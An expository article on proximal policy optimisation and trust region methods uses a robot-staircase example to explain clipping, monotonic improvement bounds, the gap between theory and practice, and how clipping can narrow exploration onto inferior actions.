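# Exploration in proximal policy optimisation and why trust regions do not make learning safe

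## How a policy learns by trial and error, and what PPO does

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a system learns from the rewards it receives for its actions. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) presented it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* as a simpler alternative to trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an algorithm from 2015. Both algorithms change the system's behaviour in many small steps, on the reasoning that data about its current behaviour are a fair guide to behaviour that differs only slightly. PPO has since become a standard tool for training walking robots in simulation, and many current methods for training language models by reinforcement learning use its update rule.

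### A robot, a staircase and one choice

Suppose that a legged robot has to cross a room to a charging point, and that an open staircase leads down from the middle of the floor. The robot's *state* at each moment consists of its position, joint angles and speed. It takes an *action*, a movement of the joints, which brings it to another state and earns a *reward*, a number that may be zero. To keep the arithmetic short, we ignore the joints and give the robot a single choice at the door. It can walk along the edge of the stairwell, which takes five steps, or go round by the wall, which takes eight. It earns 10 points for arriving and none for anything else. On the edge route, the robot falls down the stairs one time in ten, which ends the attempt without points.

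One attempt from start to finish is an *episode*, and its *return* is the sum of its discounted rewards. A reward that arrives after *t* steps is multiplied by γ to the power *t*, where γ, the *discount factor*, lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a completed crossing by the edge has a return of 10 × 0.9⁵, or 5.90, and a detour has a return of 10 × 0.9⁸, or 4.30. Counting the falls, the edge route has an average return of 5.31.

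A *policy*, written π(a|s), is the rule that gives the probability of each action *a* in each state *s*. Usually a neural network computes these probabilities, and learning means adjusting the network's parameters, θ, so that the expected return rises. Let the robot begin by choosing either route with probability 0.5. The *value* of standing at the door, V(s), is the return that this policy earns from there on average: 4.81. The *advantage* of an action is the difference it makes to take that action once and follow the policy afterwards:

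$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

where Q(s,a) is the expected return after taking *a* in *s*. The edge route has an advantage of about +0.5 and the detour about −0.5. So the only route on which the robot ever falls is also the one with the positive advantage, because a fall enters the calculation merely as 10 points not earned.

The robot starts with none of these figures and must estimate them from its own crossings. The estimates are noisy. A successful crossing by the edge looks 1.1 points better than average, and one that ends on the stairs looks 4.8 points worse; the mean settles near +0.5 only over many crossings. Most implementations reduce the noise by training a second network, the *critic*, to predict V(s).

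### Exploration by chance alone

PPO and TRPO are both policy-gradient methods. Such a method runs the policy, records states, actions and rewards, and computes a direction in which to move the parameters:

$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\,\hat A_t\right)$$

The symbol Ê stands for the average over the recorded time steps, and the hat on A marks an estimate. The gradient of log π points in the direction that makes the action *a* more likely in that state. The advantage pushes the parameters in that direction if it is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative, with a strength that depends on its size.

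The average includes only actions that the policy took. If no crossing in the batch went round by the wall, the batch holds no evidence about the wall, and the detour's probability changes only as a side effect of changes to the edge route's probability. This is *on-policy* learning, which uses only data that the current policy has just collected. PPO discards all of its recorded transitions after each update (Sabatini, Li and Hutter, 2026, *Bridging the Gap*). This is tolerable in a simulator but a problem on a physical machine, where new data is harder to collect.

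PPO's only source of new experience is therefore the randomness of its own policy. OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, a documentation page for the company's teaching code, describes PPO as exploring by sampling actions from the latest version of its policy. It adds that the policy typically becomes less random during training, because the updates favour rewards already found. According to the page, the policy may therefore get stuck in a local optimum (a policy that no small change improves, although a better one exists).

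*Policy entropy* measures how much of this randomness remains. For a state with a finite number of actions it is

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\ln \pi(a|s)$$

At the door, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, the entropy H is ln 2, or about 0.69, the highest possible for two actions. It falls to 0.33 when the probabilities are 0.9 for the edge and 0.1 for the detour, and to 0.06 when they are 0.99 and 0.01. In a batch of 100 crossings, these three policies take 50, 10 and 1 detours on average. The third has a 0.99¹⁰⁰ chance, or about 37 per cent, of taking none. When actions are continuous, as joint angles are, the network usually outputs the centre of a bell curve for each joint, and the curve's standard deviation determines how much the robot explores, as the split between routes does here. If the curve is narrow, the robot tries only small variations on what it already does.

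### Limiting the step: TRPO

Advantages measured under the policy that collected a batch no longer hold once the parameters have changed a lot, because the robot would reach different states. But taking only one gradient step per batch wastes data. In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues report that repeated, unconstrained steps on the same data often produce destructively large policy changes.

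Any restraint needs a measure of change. For a single action the measure is the *probability ratio*, the action's new probability divided by its old one:

$$r_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t|s_t)}$$

It equals 1 before any update. For a whole distribution over actions, the usual measure is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler):

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)\,\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)}{\pi_\theta(a|s)}$$

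The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. Swapping them generally changes the result, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. If the robot's probabilities change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.020.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, turned this into a rule for updating. TRPO looks for the parameters that

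$$\text{maximise}\quad \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left(r_t(\theta)\,\hat A_t\right)\qquad\text{subject to}\quad \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left(\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot|s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|s_t))\right)\le\delta$$

The first expression is the *surrogate objective*. It estimates how much better the new policy would do on the states that the old policy visited, and for very small policy changes, increasing it also increases the true expected return. The constraint defines the *trust region*, the set of policies close enough to the old one for the estimate to be useful. The rule is based on a theorem that bounds how far the expected return can fall below the estimate. The penalty derived from the theorem would make the steps very small, so TRPO uses a fixed limit on the average divergence instead.

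The TRPO locomotion experiments set the limit δ to 0.01. If the door were the only state, this limit would let the probability of the edge route rise from 0.5 to at most about 0.57 in one update. To find the best policy inside the region, TRPO uses a linear approximation of the objective and a quadratic approximation of the constraint, then searches along the resulting direction for a step that improves the objective and satisfies the constraint. On the harder tasks, TRPO learned to make a simulated hopper and a simulated walker move forward, while an otherwise similar method with a fixed penalty coefficient did not, even at the best step size the experimenters could find.

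### PPO's clipped objective

TRPO is complicated to implement, and it does not combine with some common network designs, for instance those in which the policy and the critic share parameters. PPO drops the constraint and alters the objective:

$$L(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left(\min(u_t,\,c_t)\right),\qquad u_t = \hat A_t\,r_t(\theta),\qquad c_t = \hat A_t\cdot\text{clip}(r_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)$$

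Each sample therefore contributes the smaller of two terms, the unclipped term u, which TRPO also uses, and the clipped term c. The clip function raises any ratio below 1 − ε to 1 − ε and lowers any ratio above 1 + ε to 1 + ε. The PPO paper suggests an ε of 0.2, which gives limits of 0.8 and 1.2. For example, the robot's first batch includes one crossing by the edge, with an estimated advantage of +0.5, and one by the wall, with an estimated advantage of −0.5. Both routes had a probability of 0.5 at the time. The table shows what each crossing contributes to the objective as the optimiser changes the probability of the action taken.

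| Action taken | New probability | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge (+0.5) | 0.60 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Edge (+0.5) | 0.70 | 1.4 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Edge (+0.5) | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Detour (−0.5) | 0.40 | 0.8 | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Detour (−0.5) | 0.30 | 0.6 | −0.30 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Detour (−0.5) | 0.70 | 1.4 | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.70 |

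The edge crossing's contribution grows until the action's probability reaches 0.6. Above that, the contribution stays at 0.60, so this sample's gradient is zero. The detour's contribution improves as its probability falls from 0.5 to 0.4, then also stays constant. Each limit applies in only one direction. If the optimiser has made the good action less likely or the bad one more likely, the minimum is the unclipped term, and its full gradient pulls the policy back.

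Clipping removes the incentive to move the policy further but doesn't prevent it from moving. All states share one network, so gradients from other samples can still move a ratio past 1.2. OpenAI warns that the new policy can still end up too far from the old one, so its teaching code stops the update once the average KL divergence passes a threshold.

The original test used seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs of each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82, the best version with a KL penalty scored 0.74, and the version with no restraint scored −0.39. The last score is negative because of a single task, a running figure called half cheetah, on which unrestrained learning ended far below random behaviour. The evidence that some restraint is better than none is stronger than the evidence that clipping beats a KL penalty,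 because clipping's lead is modest, each version had only 21 runs, and the experimenters chose the settings using the same scores.

The full PPO objective may also include an *entropy bonus*, a small reward for keeping the policy random. Its stated purpose is "to ensure sufficient exploration", but the comparison on the seven robot tasks did not use it. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) gives typical present-day settings for a four-legged robot, with a clip range of 0.2, unchanged since 2017, and an entropy bonus weight of 0.01.

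PPO training repeatedly collects a batch with the current policy, estimates the advantages, makes several passes over the batch with the clipped objective, and then discards the batch. *SleepWalking* (2026) trains legged robots this way on terrain that is two-thirds stairs. It runs 4,096 simulated robots in parallel for 24 control steps each, which produces 98,304 transitions per batch. PPO goes through each batch five times, in four portions per pass. The loop runs 6,000 times, for a total of about 590 million transitions.

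### Where PPO is at work in 2025 and 2026

PPO is widely used to train simulated robots of this kind. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) calls it the de facto standard for training in simulation for use on real robots, and notes that widely used software often supports no other algorithm. But Sabatini and colleagues modified soft actor-critic, a rival algorithm that stores and reuses past experience, and report that the modified version matches PPO on seven legged robots, using reward functions that others had designed for PPO.

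The other large use is the post-training of language models, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. Here the model is the policy. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a state as the prompt together with everything produced so far, and an action as the next token (a word or piece of a word). Rewards come from human preferences, from other AI systems or from checks such as running the code that the model wrote. PPO was long the standard algorithm for this too, according to *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026). The best-known algorithm derived from it is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as fast becoming the standard for models that act through tools. GRPO has no critic, so it samples a group of answers to the same prompt and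 computes each answer's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of four answers are right and earn 1 point, and the wrong ones earn 0, the right answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. GRPO and its variants keep the ratio and the clip, according to *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026), which examines whether training could do without the ratio. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (2026) lists one variant that computes the ratio for a whole answer at a time, and another with unequal upper and lower limits for the clip.

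In a simulator, a robot that falls down the stairs can be reset, and a policy that settles too early on one route wastes some computing time. Both failures are more serious for a physical robot, or for a language model with access to systems that people depend on. Does PPO explore enough if it tries only the actions its own randomness produces? And do small policy updates make exploration safe?

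## What monotonic improvement guarantees, and how much of it PPO keeps

Monotonic improvement means that no update lowers the policy's expected return. In the TRPO paper, Schulman and colleagues proved that a particular update rule has this property, and their proof is the main argument for keeping each new policy close to the previous one. TRPO and PPO both use only approximations of that rule, and PPO's is looser.

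### An exact formula and its approximation

Write η(π) for the expected discounted return of a policy π. In 2002 Sham Kakade and John Langford published a formula, now usually called the *performance difference lemma*, that compares two policies exactly:

$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}}) = \eta(\pi_{\text{old}}) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{new}}}\left(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t A_{\text{old}}(s_t,a_t)\right)$$

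The new policy chooses the actions and so determines which states come up, but the advantages are the old policy's. The proof starts from the fact that, on average, the advantage of a step equals its reward, plus γ times the value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. In the discounted sum over an episode, the value of every later state is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. This leaves the new policy's discounted reward minus the old policy's value at the start.

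At the robot's door, the edge route had an advantage of about +0.505 and the detour −0.505. If the probability of taking the edge rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the lemma gives a change in expected return of 0.6 × 0.505 − 0.4 × 0.505, or 0.10, which raises it from 4.81 to 4.91. Averaging the two routes' returns directly gives the same figure.

Grouping the terms by state instead of by time step gives

$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}}) = \eta(\pi_{\text{old}}) + \sum_s \rho_{\text{new}}(s)\sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}(a|s)\,A_{\text{old}}(s,a)$$

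Here ρ(s) is the discounted count of visits to state *s*: the probability of starting in *s*, plus γ times the probability of being there one step later, and so on. If the inner sum is zero or more in every state, the return cannot fall, however the visits change. With a neural network and estimated advantages, the sum will almost always be negative in some states. Whether the return falls then depends on how often the new policy visits those states, which nobody knows before running it.

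The surrogate objective avoids this difficulty by using the old policy's visits:

$$L_{\text{old}}(\pi_{\text{new}}) = \eta(\pi_{\text{old}}) + \sum_s \rho_{\text{old}}(s)\sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}(a|s)\,A_{\text{old}}(s,a)$$

TRPO maximises this quantity, up to a constant and a scale factor. At the old policy, its value and gradient match those of the true return, so it is reliable for very small steps, but the gradient does not determine how small they must be.

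Adding a second decision to the robot's route shows where the error comes from. Suppose that halfway along the stairwell the robot can walk or run, and that it falls only if it runs there. A fall costs 1 point, and there are no other rewards and no discounting. The old policy takes the edge with probability 0.1 and then runs with probability 0.1, so it falls in 1 per cent of episodes. An update raises both probabilities to 0.2, which raises the true rate to 4 per cent. The surrogate predicts only 3 per cent, because it multiplies the increase in the probability of running by the old probability of taking the edge. The error of 1 percentage point is the product of the two changes, 0.1 × 0.1. If both changes were half as large, the error would be a quarter as large.

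### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford built an update rule on this property of the error. Their *conservative policy iteration* finds the policy π′ that maximises the surrogate, then moves only a fraction α of the way towards it:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s) = \pi_{\text{old}}(a|s) + \alpha\left(\pi'(a|s) - \pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)\right)$$

In the slightly simplified form that Schulman and colleagues give, the new return satisfies

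$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge L_{\text{old}}(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \frac{2\varepsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2$$

where ε is the largest size, in any state, of the average advantage of π′. The surrogate gain grows in proportion to α and the penalty in proportion to α². If π′ offers any gain at all, a small enough α therefore guarantees an improvement.

Such an α can be very small. If γ is 0.99 and ε is 1, the discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), or 100, so the surrogate gain is at most 100α, while the penalty is 19,800α². The difference is greatest when α is about 0.0025, which means the robot follows the better policy in about one decision out of 400. The guaranteed gain is then at most about 0.13.

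The new policy is a mixture of the old one and π′, which is also awkward to implement with neural networks. A single network generally can't reproduce a mixture of two networks of the same size, so an implementation would have to keep the earlier networks as well.

### TRPO's bound

TRPO's theorem removes the need for mixtures. It measures how much the policy changes in a state by the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities. For example, changing the probabilities of two actions from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.4 gives a distance of 0.1. α is now the largest such distance in any state.

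The proof imagines running both policies on the same random numbers, arranged so that they choose the same action at each step with a probability of at least 1 − α. While they agree they pass through the same states, and the surrogate makes no error. The probability that they have disagreed before step *t* is at most 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ. Once they have, the surrogate's error at that step is at most 4α max|A|, where max|A| is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. Adding up the errors over time, with discounting, gives a total of at most 4γ max|A| α²/(1 − γ)². The square of the total variation distance never exceeds the KL divergence, so the bound also holds in this form:

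$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge L_{\text{old}}(\pi_{\text{new}}) - C\,\max_s \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}),\qquad C=\frac{4\gamma\max|A|}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

For every candidate policy, the right-hand side is a lower bound on the true return. At the old policy, the bound equals the true return because the divergence there is zero. So if an algorithm picks the policy with the highest bound, that bound is at least as high as the old return, and the new return is at least as high as the bound. Repeating the procedure therefore gives monotonic improvement, meaning that the expected return never falls, although it may stay the same.

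The argument assumes that the algorithm has the exact advantage of every action in every state and finds the true maximum. Its conclusion is about expected return, which is an average over episodes.

### The bound at an ordinary step size

TRPO's simulated robot experiments used a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a KL divergence limit of 0.01. If max|A| is 1, the penalty coefficient C is 4 × 0.99 / 0.0001 = 39,600, so a divergence of 0.01 lowers the guaranteed return by 396.

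The surrogate gain must be far below that figure. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, which is 0.071 here. At best, the update moves that much probability in every state from an action with an advantage of −1 to one with an advantage of +1. This gains 0.141 per step, or 14.1 over the 100 discounted visits.

| Maximum KL | Largest possible surrogate gain | Penalty in the bound | Best guaranteed change in return |
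|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 14.1 | 396 | −382 |
| 0.001 | 4.5 | 39.6 | −35 |
| 0.0001 | 1.4 | 4.0 | −2.5 |
| 0.00001 | 0.45 | 0.40 | +0.05 |

At TRPO's own step size, then, the theorem allows the return to fall by at least 382 points. With advantages of this size, no policy of any kind could lower it by more than 100, so the guarantee is empty. It starts to promise an improvement only at divergences below about 0.000013, and even then never more than 0.13 points per update. Changing the units of reward makes no difference, because max|A| multiplies the largest possible gain and the penalty alike. (One very large penalty for a rare event does make a difference: it raises C everywhere, while the gain available in most states stays as it was.)

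Much of the shortfall comes from loose steps in the proof. Using Pinsker's inequality throughout halves the penalty to 198. Using the sum over time before its final simplification gives a penalty of only about 25. That is still more than 14.1, so the theorem does not guarantee improvement at this step size, but the margin is far smaller than in the usual form of the bound.

The same ingredients also limit how much a single update can change the return. If the divergence is at most 0.01 in *every* state, the new policy's average advantage lies between −0.141 and +0.141 in each state, so by the performance difference lemma the return can change by at most 14.1 in either direction. A trust region this strict caps the damage from one update, but it does not guarantee that the update helps. Losses can also add up over many updates, and TRPO's robot experiments ran for 200.

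### What TRPO gives up

TRPO departs from the theorem in several ways, most of which Schulman and colleagues list. It replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the divergence, and it applies that limit to the mean over the visited states, whereas the theorem needs the maximum. For example, among 100 equally visited states, an update could leave 99 unchanged and move the action probabilities in the last from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.965 and 0.035. The divergence in that state is 1.0, but the mean is 0.01, so TRPO would accept the step. The 14-point cap would no longer apply, since it depends on the maximum.

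There is only weak evidence that constraining the mean KL divergence is a fair substitute for constraining the maximum. The experimenters could practically compute the maximum only on cart-pole, a simple balancing task where the policy had six parameters. Learning was somewhat slower with the maximum than with the mean, and they concluded that the two constraints have similar effects.

TRPO also estimates advantages from samples, whereas its theorem assumes exact ones. Kakade and Langford's analysis allowed for estimation error, and the TRPO paper states that the same arguments would carry over, but omits them.

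TRPO ends each update by searching for a step that improves the surrogate within the limit, a safeguard that has no counterpart in the theorem. Without this search, TRPO occasionally took steps that caused "a catastrophic degradation of performance". However, the search checks the surrogate on the old data, not the return that the new policy will earn.

### What PPO gives up

Wang, He and colleagues (2019) proved in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* that PPO's clipping does not guarantee that the probability ratio stays within the clipping range or that the KL divergence stays within any bound.

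Because all samples share one network, a ratio already outside the range moves further out if the combined gradient of the other samples pushes it outward. Common optimisers add momentum, which carries over part of earlier gradients and can have the same effect. Over a million samples from benchmark tasks, this outward push occurred in 25 to 45 per cent of cases, depending on the task. With an upper limit of 1.2, the largest ratios exceeded 4 on every simulated robot task. On three of the tasks, over 30 per cent of the ratios ended outside the range.

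*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) points out a similar weakness at the start of each update. All ratios equal 1 at that moment, so clipping affects no sample and the first gradient step is the same as without clipping. The size of that step depends on the slope of the objective and the optimiser's settings.

Even a bounded ratio would not bound the divergence, because PPO computes the ratio only for actions in the batch. Suppose the robot has a third route, a ramp, and the old probabilities are 0.5 for the edge, 0.25 for the wall and 0.25 for the ramp. The batch contains one crossing, by the edge. An update could leave the edge at 0.5 but move the wall to 0.4999 and the ramp to 0.0001. The only ratio PPO computes is then exactly 1, yet the divergence is about 1.8, and it grows without limit as the ramp's probability approaches zero. The same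 can happen with continuous actions, where the bell curve can narrow and its centre shift while the density at the sampled action stays the same. This matters in practice because a robot with continuous joint angles hardly ever returns to exactly the same state, so the batch holds a single action for each one.

Engstrom and colleagues found that, on a simulated humanoid, the largest ratios repeatedly exceeded the limit, but the mean divergence stayed small for TRPO and for two versions of PPO. Wang and colleagues found that the maximum divergence grew during training. The two results are compatible, since the mean can stay small while the maximum grows. Like TRPO, PPO tends to keep the mean change small when well tuned, but the theorem requires the maximum change to be small.

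### How far practice departs from the theory

The proof also depends on accurate advantage estimates and a surrogate that predicts the true return. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) measured both while PPO and TRPO trained a simulated hopper, walker and humanoid. Each update used 2,048 state-action pairs, which was typical at the time.

At several points in training, they estimated the policy's "true" gradient from up to ten million state-action pairs and compared it with gradients computed from batches of ordinary size. The agreement was poor, and it was worse later in training and on harder tasks. Sometimes the correlation was zero or negative. The critic's predictions fitted their training targets well but differed from the actual returns by about 50 per cent. Even so, using the critic as a baseline helped, since policies trained without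 one earned almost ten times less reward.

To test the surrogate, Ilyas and colleagues moved the humanoid's policy along the direction of an update and estimated the true reward at each point from a million state-action pairs. Early in training, the surrogate and the reward rose together. Later, directions that raised the surrogate often lowered the reward. With much larger batches, the two rose together again for TRPO, but PPO's step still lowered the reward.

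Batch sizes have grown since 2018. The recent robot training described earlier used 98,304 transitions per batch, 48 times as many, so its gradients are probably less noisy. The mismatch in PPO's surrogate is harder to dismiss as a result of small batches, because it persisted with larger ones.

If PPO departs so far from its theory, something else may account for its success. Largely the same team examined this in the 2020 study. They identified nine details in OpenAI's standard PPO code that the PPO paper barely described or left out, including rescaling the rewards, normalising the robot's observations, initialising the networks in a particular way and reducing the learning rate during training. They ran PPO and TRPO with and without these details, and also trained a PPO without clipping. They tuned the settings of each version and trained at least 80 policies for every average in the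 table.

| Algorithm | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO with details, no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

On the hopper, the implementation details improved PPO by 17 per cent and TRPO by 21 per cent, while switching algorithms changed the score by at most 5 per cent. On the humanoid, TRPO with the details clearly beat PPO. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the details account for most of PPO's advantage over TRPO, and that clipping is not necessary for high performance.

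The second conclusion needs a qualification, because the search for the best settings gave the version without clipping learning rates five to seven and a half times lower than standard PPO's. Those lower rates kept its steps small. Wang and colleagues found that learning failed on all their robot tasks when they removed clipping or widened the clipping range from 0.2 to 0.6. Together, the two experiments suggest that PPO needs some limit on the size of its steps, and that clipping is one of several ways to impose it.

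### Collapse, and attempts to repair the trust region

An oversized step does more harm in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning, because the policy collects its own training data. After a bad update, a classifier still sees correct examples in the next batch, but a walking robot may do nothing but fall, and its data then contain little about how to walk. The return can collapse and stay low. The trust region does not help the policy recover, because it is now centred on the damaged policy.

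*Learning to Constrain Policy Optimization with Virtual Trust Region* (Le, George and colleagues, 2022) addresses this weakness by storing past policies and training a second network to combine them into a "virtual" policy. Two KL penalties pull the new policy towards the old one and the virtual one, with more weight on whichever has the higher estimated return. On Pendulum, a small balancing task, PPO averaged −591 over five runs even at its best clipping range, while the new method reached −133. But a version of PPO with an adaptive KL penalty reached −148, so most of that gap comes from replacing the clip rather than from using the stored policies. On the other two control tasks, the new method led PPO by only 2 to 3 per cent.

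Truly PPO, a variant by Wang and colleagues, fixes the clip itself. It tests the KL divergence in each state instead of the ratio, and beyond the limit it subtracts a penalty that pushes the policy back. Over ten runs per task, it reached a set score on the walker after 244,000 steps on average, against 454,000 for PPO. On the hopper the figures were 166,000 and 267,000. On two easier tasks it did about as well as PPO or slightly worse. Truly PPO also has a theorem of monotonic improvement, which uses the maximum divergence and gives the penalty the weight C. The experiments used a weight of 5, so the theorem does not cover the algorithm as tested, which is also true of TRPO.

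More recent work questions the KL divergence as a measure. Because it is an average over actions, it can stay small while a rare action's probability multiplies. If an action goes from 0.001 to 0.01, its ratio is 10, but the divergence is only 0.007. Trivedi, Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Regions Sell, But Who's Buying?*, attribute much of the instability in training to such spikes. They propose to measure overlap instead, through the *Bhattacharyya coefficient*:

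$$\rho_s = \sum_a \sqrt{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s)}$$

The overlap between two distributions equals 1 when they are the same and 0 when they share no actions. One algorithm penalises a loss of overlap. The other, BPPO, clips the square root of the probability ratio. With ε at 0.2, it stops rewarding changes once the ratio leaves the range from 0.64 to 1.44.

In nine runs of 10 million steps on a simulated humanoid, PPO stopped improving early, and its probability ratios drifted down towards 1 or below. BPPO kept improving and maintained a wider spread of ratios. Trivedi and colleagues take this as a sign that PPO's updates had shrunk too far. But BPPO allows a wider range of ratios than PPO at the same ε, which may explain part of the difference.

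Limiting the loss of overlap does not close the theoretical gap either. For small steps, losing 0.0025 of overlap corresponds to a KL divergence of 0.01. The tenfold increase in the rare action's probability reduces overlap by only 0.0023, so a limit of 0.0025 would allow it. BPPO's clip has the same form as PPO's, and updates on other samples can push a ratio past it in the same way.

### The case for the theory

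Defenders of the theory usually argue that the constant C never needed to be practical. The derivation shows that the surrogate is accurate to first order and that its error grows with the square of the policy change, which is a good reason to take several small steps instead of one large one, whatever the exact constant. A worst-case bound must also hold for tasks in which every disagreement between the policies leads to the worst possible states, and robot walking tasks are rarely like that.

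The experiments support this reading. Schulman and colleagues report that TRPO tended to improve steadily with little tuning, despite its approximations. The policies that Ilyas and colleagues studied kept improving despite poor gradient estimates. Across the variants that Wang and colleagues compared, performance generally rose as updates were restrained more strongly, from no clipping to loose clipping, ordinary clipping, and finally clipping with a penalty.

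All of this evidence concerns training curves, which average over many episodes and usually over several runs. It makes PPO a reasonable choice when an occasional bad update wastes only computing time, but it does not guarantee that any particular update improves the policy. Neither TRPO nor PPO tests whether the new policy earns less reward than the old one before using it to collect the next batch. On a physical robot, a drop in performance therefore first appears in the robot's movements.

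## How clipping and shrinking variance narrow the search

The limits that keep PPO's updates small also affect which actions the policy keeps trying. Once an action's probability falls close to zero, the policy almost never tries it, however good it is. With a finite set of actions, clipping can cause this by slowing increases in probability more for rare actions than for common ones. With continuous actions, the Gaussian the policy samples from can narrow before its mean reaches a good action.

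### Gains in proportion to present probability

PPO's clip stops rewarding an increase in an action's probability once it reaches 1.2 times its old value. Leaving aside overshoots, an action with a probability of 0.6 can therefore gain 0.12 in one update, while an action with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002. *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) argues that this difference can drive out the best action, because probabilities add up to 1 and any gain by a common action leaves less for the others.

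Their example is a *bandit*, a problem without states in which each episode consists of a single action, or "arm". The rewards are 1 for the best arm, 0.5 for a mediocre arm and −50 for the worst arm. The initial policy samples them with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and each update uses one sample. If the reward is positive, the update multiplies the sampled arm's probability by 1.2 and subtracts half the increase from each of the other two arms. If the reward is negative, it multiplies the probability by 0.8 and adds half the decrease to each of the other two.

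| Arm drawn | Chance of the draw | Change in the best arm's probability | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.2 | +0.04 | +0.008 |
| Mediocre | 0.6 | −0.06 | −0.036 |
| Worst | 0.2 | +0.02 | +0.004 |
| All | 1.0 | | −0.024 |

On average, then, the first update lowers the best arm's probability from 0.2 to 0.176 and raises the mediocre arm's from 0.6 to 0.672. By the sixth update, according to Wang and colleagues, the best arm's probability is down to about 0.001. Its reward is twice as large, but that makes no difference here because any positive reward raises the ratio all the way to 1.2. The mediocre arm gains because the policy draws it three times as often as the best arm.

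Their theorem covers a bandit with *n* arms. The best arm's expected probability falls with every update if, at the start,

$$n\,\pi(\text{best})^2 < \sum_{\text{mediocre}}\pi(a)^2-\sum_{\text{bad}}\pi(a)^2$$

where the first sum covers the other arms with positive rewards and the second covers those with negative rewards. In the example, the left side is 0.12 and the right side 0.32. If all three arms start at one third, the condition fails, and Wang and colleagues note that a uniform start may avoid the problem when actions are discrete. In this simplified model, however, a uniform start makes the best and the mediocre arm interchangeable, so each is equally likely to take over.

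The theorem depends on the simplifying assumptions that each update reaches the clipping limit and that the resulting probabilities need no correction. But three draws of the mediocre arm in a row would raise its probability to 0.6 × 1.2³, or 1.04, and push the other two below zero. The analysis also uses raw rewards instead of advantages. This has a limited effect because the initial policy's average reward is −9.5, which gives the best arm an advantage of 10.5 and the mediocre arm an advantage of 10. Both look like large improvements next to a loss of 50. The mediocre arm's advantage turns negative only when the worst arm has become about a hundred times rarer than the best one.

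The most important simplification is the single draw per update. If a batch instead contained all three arms in proportion to their probabilities, maximising the clipped objective would raise the best arm's probability from 0.2 to at least 0.24, because the worst arm would lose enough probability for both of the others to gain. The best arm's probability would then keep rising in later updates. The best arm therefore loses probability because of batches in which it does not appear. Such batches are normal with continuous actions, since a batch usually holds only one action for each state. The network generalises between similar states, which weakens the effect by an unknown amount.

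Wang and colleagues also ran PPO on two bandits, with ten random starting points for each. PPO became stuck on an inferior choice in three runs on the three-armed bandit and two on a continuous one, which paid 0.5 for actions between 1 and 2, and 1 for actions between 2.5 and 5. (A bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1 puts 14 per cent of its draws in the first interval and 0.6 per cent in the second.) Plain policy gradient, which has no clip, found the optimum, and Wang and colleagues infer that the constant clipping range is the main cause. The inference fits the arithmetic, but it is based on five failures in 20 runs.

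### Clip ranges that vary

The remedy in the same paper, TRGPPO, gives each action its own clipping range. The limits are the largest and smallest ratios that the action can reach while the KL divergence in that state stays within δ. For an action with an old probability *p*, they are the two solutions X of

$$(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-pX}-p\ln X=\delta$$

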